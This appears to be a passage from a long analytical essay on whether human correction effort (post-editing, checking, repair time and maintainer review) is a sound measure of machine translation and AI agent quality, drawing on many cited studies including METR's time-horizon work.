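The strongest counterargument is that editors may keep the draft's wording because it is good. Toral also acknowledges that technical texts need consistent terms, so less variety isn't always worse.

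People who compare the finished texts often see little wrong with post-editing. Toral describes a study in which Spanish-speaking immigrants in Canada chose between versions of library information. Of these readers, 49% preferred the post-edited version, 42% the human translation and 9% the raw machine translation. Toral also describes a study by Daems, De Clercq and Macken in which neither translation students nor a computer classifier with 55 features could tell post-edited news from human translation.

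There are exceptions. Readers of a German software manual rated the post-edited version higher for accuracy but the human translation higher for style, and 63% preferred it overall. Green and colleagues also cite a test at the company Tilde in which post-editing was faster but every translator made more errors.

More recent results from other fields mostly support the reply. *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues, 2026) studied 11 teaching assistants on a university machine-learning course. After marking each answer, they could write feedback to the student, and for a random half of the answers they first saw an AI draft. Their final feedback had an average similarity of 0.60 to the draft, where identical texts score 1. Experts who didn't know which feedback was which compared 105 pairs. They preferred the AI-assisted version in 62% of pairs, usually because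 it was more specific, and the unaided version in 4%, although most of these preferences were mild.

The drafts improved the feedback, but the assistants saved no time, so a metric based on time would have missed the benefit.

In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, junior radiologists who edited AI drafts produced better reports than colleagues who wrote their own on the same patients, with average quality scores of 4.36 and 4.12 respectively.

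Editors seem willing to change the drafts they are given. *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026) found that human post-editors changed 52% of the segments in other people's drafts and were very slightly more likely to change the more literal ones.

### A comparison that could separate the two readings

Final texts should resemble their drafts whether translators keep the wording for good reason or because the draft anchored them, so more measurements of similarity won't distinguish the two explanations. A better experiment would have translators work on the same source texts unaided, from a strong draft and from a weak one. Judges who didn't know how each translation was produced would then rate the results.

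| | Wording of the final texts | Blind ratings of quality |
|---|---|---|
| The draft has no influence | Equally close to any draft, whichever one the translator saw | Same as unaided translations |
| Priming with sound acceptance | Closest to the draft the translator saw | At least as good as unaided translations, even from a weak draft |
| Anchoring | Closest to the draft the translator saw | Worse than unaided translations when the draft is weak |

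The weak draft is essential. If the final text improves with a strong draft, this may only mean that the machine found a phrase the translator would have been glad to think of. But if the same translators do worse with a weak draft than with none, they have accepted wording that they would normally have bettered. (The conditions would also need the same deadlines and a balanced order.)

Existing translation studies use parts of this design. Sanchez-Torron and Koehn found that corrected texts from their weakest engine were lower in quality, which fits anchoring, but they had no unaided translations for comparison. In *Emotion Profiling in LLM-Based Literary Translation* (2026), post-editing brought the emotional content of machine translations closer to that of a human translation, and worked better when the draft was better. This also fits anchoring, although closeness to one human translation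 isn't the same as quality.

Merali's experiment with consultants, analysts and managers suggests the opposite, since their finished work was about equally good whichever model they used. But nobody knows exactly which drafts they saw.

### Experiments on anchoring by recent AI systems

Labelling tasks help isolate anchoring because people choose from a fixed list and have no wording to reuse. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 crowd workers labelled the themes in excerpts from community conversations. In the main experiment, on health and vaccination in New York, some workers saw labels suggested by GPT-4 and others saw none. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

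| | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GPT-4's labels that the workers also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's accuracy score (F1), judged against the workers' labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

The F1 score combines how many of the workers' labels GPT-4 found with how many of its own were right, and a perfect score is 1. The score rose by 0.32 when workers saw GPT-4's suggestions, although GPT-4's labels were the same. Workers who saw the suggestions applied the label for people who based their vaccination decision on data to 19 excerpts, up from 4 without them.

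The task was subjective, and the unaided workers didn't agree closely with one another, so their labels aren't a reliable standard of correctness. Some suggestions may have pointed out themes that people had overlooked. Still, GPT-4 would have scored much higher if judged by how often reviewers changed its labels than if compared with labels people chose independently. The time figures would have understated its ability, though workers who saw suggestions also had to answer an extra question about them.

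People can also make fewer corrections when each one takes more effort. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check the same set of emissions figures, which an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Half of the participants had to type the right figure for each one they rejected. They rejected significantly fewer figures, both wrong and right, than participants who only had to click "incorrect". Overall accuracy was about the same (68% and 66%). People with a favourable attitude to AI also made fewer corrections and were less accurate, which suggests that growing trust in AI could by itself lower correction effort.

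Participants spent an average of 54 seconds checking wrong figures and 55 seconds checking right ones, so checking time in this task was almost no help in telling whether the AI was right.

Editors' beliefs about who wrote a draft also matter. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2025) asked 297 people with a computer science background to edit abstracts for an imaginary conference. Some abstracts came from published papers, and GPT-4o wrote the others from the same papers. Only half of the editors were told who had written the abstract they were editing. Reviewers then voted on the edited abstracts without knowing their source.

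| Abstract | Average edit distance | Accepted by reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Human, source not disclosed | 310 characters | 73% |
| Human, source disclosed | 248 | 74% |
| AI, source not disclosed | 245 | 71% |
| AI, source disclosed | 211 | 77% |

Editors changed the same abstract 20% less when they learned that a person had written it, although their acceptance rate was practically the same. The reduction is only just statistically significant, and individual editors varied enormously. But it is a problem for any human baseline, because how much editors correct a colleague's work may depend on whether they know a colleague wrote it.

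Without the labels, editors changed the AI abstracts less than the published human ones. The reviewers' votes did not show GPT-4o ahead of the researchers at writing abstracts, but by the logic of Translated's singularity, it had already overtaken them. Editors with doctorates changed the AI abstracts more than the human ones, so the result would also depend on which editors a company hired.

A feature unrelated to correctness can affect how much of an AI's output people keep. Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, had 173 programmers attempt a coding problem alone and then improve their solution using one from an AI. Whether the AI's code included explanatory comments significantly affected how closely the final code resembled it, regardless of the programmers' expertise.

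*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the ideal comparison. In it, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs giving their views on political issues. One of three AI models then wrote a version for them, and they edited it until it reflected their opinion. About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing how each one had been written.

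Writers edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, and usually very little. Judged by the amount of editing, the models expressed people's opinions almost perfectly. The writers seemed to agree, since they preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases, and about half the time they said this was because it reflected their opinion better.

The readers' ratings support both interpretations. On scales from 0 to 100, readers rated the AI-assisted paragraphs 9.5 points clearer and 23.4 points more informative, so the writers had good reasons to accept them. But the paragraphs also made the writers seem 4.5 points more extreme in their politics, which most writers had said they would not want. Warning a new group of writers about such changes didn't make them edit more.

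Edited paragraphs were also closer to the writer's own when the model had more information about the writer's opinion. They differed by an average of 10.5 points across 20 ratings when the model had only a number for how strongly the writer agreed with a proposition, and by 4.8 points when it had the writer's full paragraph to rewrite. If writers had corrected every draft until it matched their own view, the results should have been similar in both cases. Some of the difference comes from improvements the writers welcomed, such as clarity, but the final text clearly depended on the draft.

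One common precaution is to have people commit to their own answer before they see the machine's, as the annotators did in *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on identifying speakers' attributes from text. This preserves an independent answer to compare with the machine's, but it doesn't necessarily make people edit more carefully. The writers in Röttger and colleagues' study had all written their own paragraph first, and they still left 77% of the AI versions untouched.

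## Studies that count the errors correctors miss

An editor may leave a sentence unchanged because it is correct or because they missed an error, and the edited draft looks the same either way. To tell these cases apart, researchers need a draft whose errors they already know, either because specialists marked them or because the researchers planted them.

### Corrections equal errors times the detection rate

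Let $E$ be the number of errors in a draft and $d$ the detection rate, the share of those errors that the corrector notices and fixes. The number of corrections $C$ and the number of errors left $L$ are then

$$C=E\,d\qquad\qquad L=E\,(1-d)$$

| Per thousand words | Errors in the draft | Detection rate | Corrections | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 | 90% | 45 | 5 |
| Same machine, less thorough corrector | 50 | 60% | 30 | 20 |
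| Better machine, equally thorough corrector | 33 | 90% | 30 | 3 |

If a corrector's detection rate falls from 90% to 60% on a text with 50 errors, corrections fall from 45 to 30, and the machine appears to have improved when it has not changed. A real improvement could also produce 30 corrections, but with detection still at 90%, the finished text would contain about 3 errors instead of 20. Overlooking more errors also shortens the recorded correction time, as in the earlier example of a tired editor.

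As with anchoring, the detection rate can distort a trend only if it changes at the same time as the machine.

The errors in a draft are the ones corrected plus the ones left over ($E=C+L$). The steady error counts in Translated's finished translations therefore support its case, as long as the people counting those errors didn't also start missing more of them.

Planting errors in the machine's output measures detection directly. If a corrector fixes 12 of 20 planted errors, the detection rate is about 60%. If the corrector also fixes 30 of the machine's own errors, that rate implies the machine made about 50. The estimate only works if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones.

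Another method uses two correctors and no planted errors. Suppose each independently fixes 30 errors, and 18 of these are the same. The second corrector then found 60% of the first one's errors. If the second corrector also found 60% of all the errors, there are again about 50 in total. Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way. The estimate is too low if some errors are hard for everyone to find.

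Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. Litvak had created the seven errors that every system missed by deleting information from the papers. Litvak cautions that nobody knows how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers.

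### Students correcting older and newer Google drafts

Yamada's *The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators* compares two groups of Japanese students who corrected machine translations of the same 486-word English Wikipedia excerpt about Steve Jobs. One group of 43 corrected the output of Google's statistical system in 2014, and a later group of 28 corrected the output of its neural system from June 2017. Yamada marked the errors in both translations and checked which of the major ones the students had fixed.

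| | Statistical draft | Neural draft |
|---|---|---|
| Major errors in the draft | 31 | 10 |
| Minor errors in the draft | 12 | 17 |
| Major errors corrected, on average | 24.1 | 6.8 |
| Share of major errors corrected | 77.7% | 68% |
| Major errors left, on average | 6.9 | 3.2 |
| Amount of editing (0 = no change) | 0.247 | 0.210 |
| Reported effort (translating from scratch = 100) | 75 | 79 |

Students who started from the neural draft left fewer than half as many major errors in the final text. But they corrected a smaller share of the major errors in their draft, and both groups fell below the 85% that Yamada treats as the professional standard.

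The fall in the correction rate had little effect on the trend. Major errors in the draft fell by 68% and corrections by 72%, so counting corrections would have exaggerated the improvement only slightly. The effort measures would have understated it by much more. The amount of editing fell by just 15%, and the effort students reported did not differ significantly between the groups, so a company relying on reported effort would have missed most of the progress between the two systems.

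Yamada's explanation is that the neural system made errors like the students' own. Mistranslation was the most common error both in the neural draft and in the students' unaided translations, where it made up 42% of the total. The statistical draft had many untranslated words, overly literal phrases and wrong particles, which are easier to see and fix.

Students had the most trouble with two sentences in both experiments. In one, the source says that the Apple executive Gil Amelio "turned to" the company NeXT, but the neural draft says in natural Japanese that he moved there. Most students missed this error. They edited the sentence less than average, and it contained 38% of all the errors they left in the neural draft. In the other, the source says that Jobs "was credited" as executive producer of *Toy Story*, but the draft says that he "became a member" of it as executive producer. Students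 edited this sentence more than average and often still got it wrong. Some wrote that Jobs had invested money. So a corrector can spend a long time editing a sentence and still leave an error in it.

The second group's correction rate may have been lower because the new neural system had removed the easier errors, not because the group was less careful. Suppose the system eliminated 21 of the original 31 major errors, and the first group had been fixing 82% of those and 68% of the other ten. The average would then drop from 77.7% to 68% even if the same students did the work with the same care. This is a simplification, because the neural system also introduced errors of its own.

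It is also possible that the correction rate did not really fall. Yamada presents the lower rate as a finding in the abstract, but reports in the conclusion that the difference was not significant. Individual students' rates ranged from about 40% to 90% in both groups, so a 10-point gap between different cohorts could easily arise by chance. The students were English majors with little training in post-editing, and they worked at home, with a week to finish and nobody timing them. Both systems are also long out of date.

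### Thirteen planted errors in professional work

Professionals miss serious errors too. For *QE4PE* (2025), Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues recruited 42 professional translators to test whether highlighting suspect words helps people correct machine translations. Twenty-four did the main editing, 12 into Italian and 12 into Dutch. The others prepared one set of highlights or judged the quality of the results.

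An open-source neural model translated 325 segments of biomedical abstracts and social media posts from English. Sarti and colleagues planted 13 critical errors in each language's drafts, for example by deleting a negation, swapping numbers or corrupting an acronym. Each of the four conditions had six translators, three per language. Every group of three included a faster, an average and a slower translator, based on an earlier timed trial.

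One condition had no highlights. In another, the highlights marked words that at least two of three other professionals had changed. The other two used automatic highlights, one based on a model trained on errors that people had marked and the other on the translation model's uncertainty about each word.

| | No highlights | Other editors' changes | Trained error model | Translation model's uncertainty |
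|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors highlighted | – | 65% | 62% | 100% |
| Planted errors fixed | 44% | 63% | 60% | 60% |
| Fixed, three corrupted acronyms in one document | 0% | 50% | 28% | 44% |
| Fixed, other ten errors | 57% | 67% | 70% | 65% |

Sarti and colleagues report that translators fixed 16–20% more of the critical errors when they were given highlights. Those figures are percentage points. According to the paper's appendix, the share of critical errors fixed rose from 44% without highlights to between 60% and 63% with them, which is about 40% more fixes.

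The 44% figure matters most for correction effort because professionals working without highlights left more than half of the planted critical errors in the text. None of the six fixed any of the three corrupted acronyms in one document, and only one fixed a fourth acronym elsewhere. Only one fixed the swapped numbers, and half restored the missing negation.

The benefit of highlights is less certain. The three acronyms that everyone missed without highlights were in the same document, and they account for 39% to 62% of the improvement, depending on the type of highlight. For the other ten errors, the gain is 8 to 13 points. With six translators per condition, one unusually careful or careless person could shift the result noticeably.

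Translators left 40% of the planted errors uncorrected even when uncertainty highlights covered all 13 of them in both languages. The highlights covered 16% to 20% of the whole text, so most were on words that translators saw no need to change. One translator called highlights "more of an eye distraction, as they often weren't actual mistakes". Most translators said that highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, although the results for the planted errors suggest that they had. Asking correctors how thorough they have been is therefore not a good substitute for testing them.

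The amount of editing was also a poor guide to the number of errors removed. Without highlights, the Dutch translators changed 14% of the text and the Italian ones 5%. Reviewers found similar numbers of errors in a sample of the drafts, 150 in Italian and 134 in Dutch. After editing, an average of 98 remained in Italian and 101 in Dutch. So the Dutch translators changed nearly three times as much text but achieved a smaller net reduction in errors. The engine would have seemed far better at Italian if judged by edit distance.

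Editing time depended heavily on the translator and the segment being edited. A statistical model explained 93% of the variation in times when it included the identities of both, but only 41% when it relied on features such as draft length, language, text type and highlights. Because both identities were dropped together, the comparison can't separate the effect of the translator from that of the segment. A segment's identity also covers both the difficulty of the source and the quality of the draft.

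Sarti and colleagues found no clear relationship between a translator's speed and how much their editing improved the text, and concluded that the faster translators weren't simply neglecting errors. That would support metrics based on time, but the quality scores were too coarse to confirm it. The scores barely reflected the effect of highlights on critical errors, so they could also have failed to reflect a few critical errors that fast translators missed.

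### Whether people miss more errors when errors are rare

As machines improve, their errors become rarer, and that rarity may make each one harder to catch. The best evidence comes from visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each comparison set searches where targets appeared about half the time against searches where they were rare, most often appearing in 2–5% of the images. In visual search studies, making targets rare has raised the share people miss from 10% to 30–40%.

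Caruso and colleagues separate two possible causes: sensitivity, which is how well people can tell targets from everything else, and the criterion, which is how much evidence they want before reporting a target. Rarity made the criterion much stricter but had no significant effect on sensitivity.

A stricter criterion also reduces false alarms. If someone misses 10% of targets and wrongly reports a target in 10% of the images without one, then under the standard model a stricter criterion that raises misses to 35% lowers false alarms to about 1.5%. In post-editing, a false alarm is a change to wording that was already correct. If the effect carried over to post-editing, editors would fix a smaller share of errors and make fewer unnecessary changes when errors were rarer, and both would reduce correction effort. According to a leading theory of the effect, people also stop searching sooner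 when they expect to find nothing, which would shorten the recorded time.

There is reason to think the low-prevalence effect carries over to editors. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that it occurs in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers, and researchers have found it hard to reduce. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most misses to drifting attention, which could affect editors as easily as anyone else.

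But the experiments that Caruso and colleagues combined used medical images, baggage, objects, shapes and single letters, and no study seems to have tested the effect on running text. Editors have to read every sentence anyway and aren't looking for one known kind of target. The shift in criterion was also significantly larger when people received feedback after every image, and editors rarely learn straight away whether they missed something. The average effect may be exaggerated, since smaller studies tended to report larger effects.

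Editors could instead overcorrect as errors become rarer. In some classification tasks without feedback, people widen a category when examples of it become rarer, and start to include things they used to exclude. An editor who did this would start changing acceptable phrases as real errors disappeared, so correction effort would stay high even though the drafts had improved.

Researchers could settle this with little effort by planting the same ten errors in a draft with few other errors and in one with many, then comparing how many of the planted errors editors fix in each. They would have to plant only a few errors, because planting many would make errors common in the cleaner draft too and might make the editors more alert.

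### Checking less because the drafts are better

A fall in detection needn't be a lapse at all. In Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, a simple model of checking explains why a sensible person would catch a smaller share of errors as they become rarer. A draft contains an important error with probability $q$. If there is one, someone who checks for $V$ minutes will notice it with probability

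$$s(V)=1-e^{-V/\kappa}$$

where $\kappa$ is the average time it takes to find. Fixing an error costs $R$ minutes and missing it costs $c$ minutes later on. The checking time that minimises the expected total cost is

$$V^*=\kappa\ln\frac{q}{q^\dagger},\qquad q^\dagger=\frac{\kappa}{c-R}$$

as long as $q$ is above $q^\dagger$. Below that, checking isn't worth the time. Lijo's example uses $\kappa=5$, $R=10$ and $c=600$, so $q^\dagger$ is about 0.85%. The formula then gives:

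| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Detection rate | Drafts with an error after checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 97% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 | 92% | 0.85% |
| 3% | 6.3 | 72% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 | 15% | 0.85% |

A checker who knows the true error rate spends less time checking as the drafts improve, so checking time is a reasonable measure of draft quality. The finished work doesn't improve, because the checker cuts back enough to offset the better drafts.

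Checking time depends on the error rate the checker expects. Someone who thinks 3% of drafts contain an error will check for 6.3 minutes whether the true figure is 3% or 30%. If it is 30%, about 8.5% of the finished drafts will still contain an error, ten times as many as if it were 3%. Checking time alone therefore can't show whether an AI system's error rate has fallen tenfold or checkers only believe it has.

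The exact numbers depend on Lijo's assumptions, which include at most one important error per draft and a checker who decides in advance how long to look. The conclusion that too much trust makes work faster and worse is more general, but Lijo has tested it only on an AI reviewer checking company figures. When the reviewer's instructions understated the drafts' error rate tenfold, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none.

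### Missed errors in AI drafts of medical notes

Correction-based measures have spread to medicine, where missed errors can harm patients. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* notes that researchers commonly measure edit distance to study how clinicians use AI-drafted replies to patients.

*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI-drafted discharge notes, which found six omissions and one invented treatment, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who edited the draft with the invented treatment removed it, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. This case is unusually clear, but a detection rate based on a single error could be far from the physicians' usual rate.

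A larger study, *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025), compared how much physicians edit AI and human drafts. Resident physicians edited two summaries of each of 100 hospital stays, one written by the patient's own doctors and one by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The residents did not know which was which. They had ten minutes to read the patient's record and three minutes to edit each summary.

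Correctors changed 31.5% of the AI summaries and 44.8% of the doctors'. Small and colleagues conclude from this that the AI summaries were better. But part of the gap comes from length, because the AI summaries were longer and the number of characters changed did not differ significantly.

Senior physicians then compared the edited versions, again without knowing who had written them. They found the AI versions more complete but slightly worse for invented or inaccurate content, where they preferred the doctors' version in 26% of comparisons, the AI version in 9.5%, and neither in the rest. Overall, they rated the two about equal. So the drafts that needed less editing ended up with more false statements, though most were minor. The three-minute limit probably contributed, and the models are several generations old.

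Correctors can also catch a much larger share of errors than they did in QE4PE. *For the record*, a review of speech technology in healthcare, reports that clinicians' review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test in which senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors planted in 200 reports, and less senior colleagues caught 80%. Those reports weren't AI drafts, and a reader who only has to find errors may do better than an editor who also has to produce a finished text. Detection rates range from 44% to nearly 90%, so a company can't safely use a rate from another task to adjust its own figures.

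Some errors survive because the editor lacks the knowledge to spot them. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026), beginners edited AI-written descriptions of videos. One draft mentioned chili sauce, a detail the AI had taken from the video's YouTube description, which the editing program didn't display. Most editors also kept some subtle spatial errors, such as a claim that a circle surrounded the centre of a neuron when it surrounded a different part of the picture.

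Omissions are even harder to catch, because there is no wrong wording to notice. A translator can find a missing clause by comparing the draft with the source line by line, but a lawyer checking an AI-drafted brief has no source text to compare it with. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that the lawyer can discover a missing controlling precedent only by redoing the research the AI was supposed to do.

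It can also be unclear whether an omission is an error. When the emergency physicians wrote notes without AI, they left out the same items as the AI drafts 58% of the time, which suggests that many of the items weren't important. But if an AI system began to leave out important items, correction effort could fall because its drafts would be shorter and quicker to read.

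## Repair time and expert review of AI agents' work

AI systems increasingly do whole jobs as well as draft text. An AI agent is a language model that works through a job in many steps, running commands and reading the results. If a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug, it returns a set of code changes, which someone then has to bring up to the project's standard. The time this takes is the agent's repair time, which corresponds to Time to Edit in translation.

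The best-known measure of agents, the time horizon, also uses human working time, but to measure the length of tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes these time horizons. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a given success rate, usually 50%.

### How a time horizon uses human time

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the calculation. Skilled contractors do most of the tasks first, as fast as they can, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. The agent then attempts each task six times. Most tasks are in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. METR fits a curve to the successes and failures, which can be written as

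$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{k}}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $k$ sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. With $h=2$ hours and $k=1$, the agent succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

Nobody corrects the agent's work in this procedure, and the human time measures how hard the task is, so priming, anchoring and careless checking can't affect it. But each attempt counts only as a success or a failure. Code that needs one more line scores the same as code that someone would have to throw away, and only repair time would distinguish them.

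An agent's chance of success can vary widely among tasks of the same length, even at its 50% horizon. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Recent time horizons

Horizons have grown very fast. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about 5 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours) for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally, because the test had few very long tasks and many of their human times were guesses. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. By May, it warned that any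 horizon above 16 hours was unreliable.

METR added much longer tasks in November, in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

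The growth rate is better established than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the human times were all wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons also depend on the choice of curve, and METR (2026) found that reasonable alternatives lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

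Equal multiples of human time don't represent equal progress. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI systems, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

All these horizons depend on tasks with checkable answers. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, which its researchers scored by hand because no program could judge whether they were good enough. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the researchers considered none of the designs useful, although their ratings had risen within a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such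 as Opus 5.5.

### Fifteen submissions that all needed repair

In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* compared the two ways of judging the same work. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. The projects' maintainers, the programmers who look after the code, had already done these tasks, taking between 20 minutes and 4 hours on each and averaging 1.3 hours. They had also written tests for their solutions, but the agent never saw those tests.

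The agent's code passed all the maintainers' tests in 38% of attempts. METR's staff reviewed one submission for each of 15 tasks and judged that none could be added to the project without changes. Every submission had at least three of five kinds of problem: faulty core function, too few tests, poor documentation, formatting errors, and other weaknesses such as long-winded code. Even the four that passed the maintainers' tests lacked adequate tests of their own.

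METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a submission acceptable. The average was 26 minutes for the four submissions that had passed the tests, which implies about 48 minutes for the 11 that had failed. Work that passed the tests therefore seemed closer to finished, as expected if repair time reflects quality.

The individual cases are less tidy, as three that METR describes in detail show:

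| What the code had to do | Core function | Kinds of problem found | Estimated repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut text without splitting an emoji or accented letter | Correct | 4 | 15 minutes |
| Support a new kind of type definition | Faulty | 3 | 20 minutes |
| Apply a function to each item in a list | Correct | 3 | 30 minutes |

The submission with a faulty core function needed less repair than one whose core function was correct. The faulty function lacked a check for a special case, which takes a few lines to add, whereas tests and documentation can take a while to write even if they are easy. The most serious fault may be among the quickest to fix, as with a wrong digit in a drug dosage.

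METR calls the repair times very rough, and nobody timed an actual repair. Reviewers estimated the times by comparing each submission with the maintainer's finished solution, which a programmer repairing an agent's code normally wouldn't have. The estimates may therefore leave out much of the time needed to work out what was wrong.

METR notes that 26 minutes is about a third of the 1.3 hours that the original work took. That fraction is based on only four submissions. The 1.3 hours is also an average over all the tasks, but the agent probably passed the tests on easier tasks than average. If those four tasks had taken their maintainers 50 minutes each, repair would have taken about half as long as the original work.

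The required standard matters as much here as in post-editing. Both projects are large, with hundreds of contributors, so they need thorough tests and documentation. Someone who wanted a script for a single afternoon could have used some of the same code unchanged. The agent also had only one attempt and basic tools, and METR suggests that a reminder about documentation might have fixed some of the problems. The study gives some evidence about ability, but only under these conditions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is also several generations old.

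### Repairing the work or starting again

How much time an agent saves also depends on what people do with work that isn't good enough. Let $H$ be the time a person needs to do the task alone, $c$ the time to check the agent's submission, $a$ the share of submissions that need no changes, and $r$ the average repair time for the others. Someone who discards every faulty submission and starts again spends an average of

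$$c+(1-a)H$$

while someone who repairs them spends

$$c+(1-a)r$$

In METR's study $a$ was 0, $H$ was 78 minutes and $r$ was 42. Suppose that checking takes 10 minutes and that METR's repair times don't already include it:

| Workflow | Average time |
|---|---|
| The maintainer does the task alone | 78 minutes |
| The maintainer tries the agent, then starts again | 88 minutes |
| The maintainer tries the agent, then repairs its work | 52 minutes |

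The same agent makes one maintainer 13% slower and saves another a third of their time, so neither figure measures the agent alone.

In practice, people would repair the submissions that look promising and discard the hopeless ones. A company that averaged only its recorded repair times would then miss the worst work, much as Translated's records can miss drafts that translators chose not to use. The average could even rise when the agent improved, because submissions that people used to discard would become just good enough to repair. The company could avoid this by counting each discarded submission at the full time it took to redo the task.

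### Maintainers' review of 296 submissions

In March 2026, METR published a larger study with actual maintainers as reviewers. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects that scores each solution by running tests. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 submissions from five AI models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. They either accepted each submission or asked for changes, as they would in their normal work.

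The maintainers also reviewed 47 human solutions without being told which submissions came from people. The projects had previously accepted all of these solutions, but the maintainers now accepted only 68%.

The rejected human work was mostly close to acceptable. On average, the maintainers rated the human solutions about 90% of the way to acceptable, and they rated roughly 85% of them at least 80% of the way there. Much of the disagreement was presumably about details on which good programmers differ. A reviewer's request for changes is therefore weak evidence that a submission is bad, whether a human or an AI agent wrote it.

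METR used the 68% as a human baseline and divided the maintainers' acceptance rates by it:

$$\text{adjusted acceptance}=\frac{\text{share of AI solutions accepted}}{\text{share of human solutions accepted}}$$

Suppose an agent passes the tests on 60% of problems, but maintainers would accept only 24% of its solutions. The raw gap is 36 percentage points. Adjusting the acceptance rate by dividing it by 68% raises it to 35%, which reduces the gap to 25 points. These numbers are invented, but METR found similar average gaps of 34.9 points before adjustment and 24.2 points after it.

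Dividing the AI acceptance rate by the human baseline corrects for taste if maintainers reject good human work and good AI work equally often. If they turn down about a third of all good work, both rates fall by the same proportion and the ratio stays the same. The correction is imperfect because some maintainers may have recognised the human solutions, which were already part of their projects, and judged them more leniently. That would raise the baseline and make the AI work look worse. A project's standards may also have changed since it accepted the original work, which would lower the baseline and make the AI work look better.

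The baseline is also imprecise because it comes from only 47 solutions. Chance alone gives the 68% a margin of error of about 13 points, which METR's confidence intervals leave out. In the invented example, the gap would be 16 points with a baseline of 55% and 30 points with a baseline of 81%. The gap would still be clear, but its size is less certain than METR's standard error of 2.7 points implies.

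METR also calculated each model's 50% time horizon twice, counting success first by the tests and then by the maintainers' decisions:

| Model | Horizon according to tests | Horizon according to maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

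The maintainers' horizons are much shorter, and the models rank in a different order. GPT-5 came second according to the tests but tied for last according to the maintainers. METR found its code quality substantially weaker than that of Anthropic's models.

These horizons are rough, because most problems in SWE-bench Verified are of similar length and METR had to extrapolate its curves beyond the data. METR is confident that the tests overstate the horizon by a lot, but is not confident that the gap is growing. The maintainers' acceptance rates rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test scores. When METR counted only models that were the best available at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

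METR warns against treating these results as a fixed limit on what the models could do. The agents had one attempt at each problem and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a reviewer's comments. Better instructions might prevent many of the complaints about style. The acceptance rates therefore measure how often first attempts meet a project's normal standards, which depends on the workflow as well as the agent's ability.

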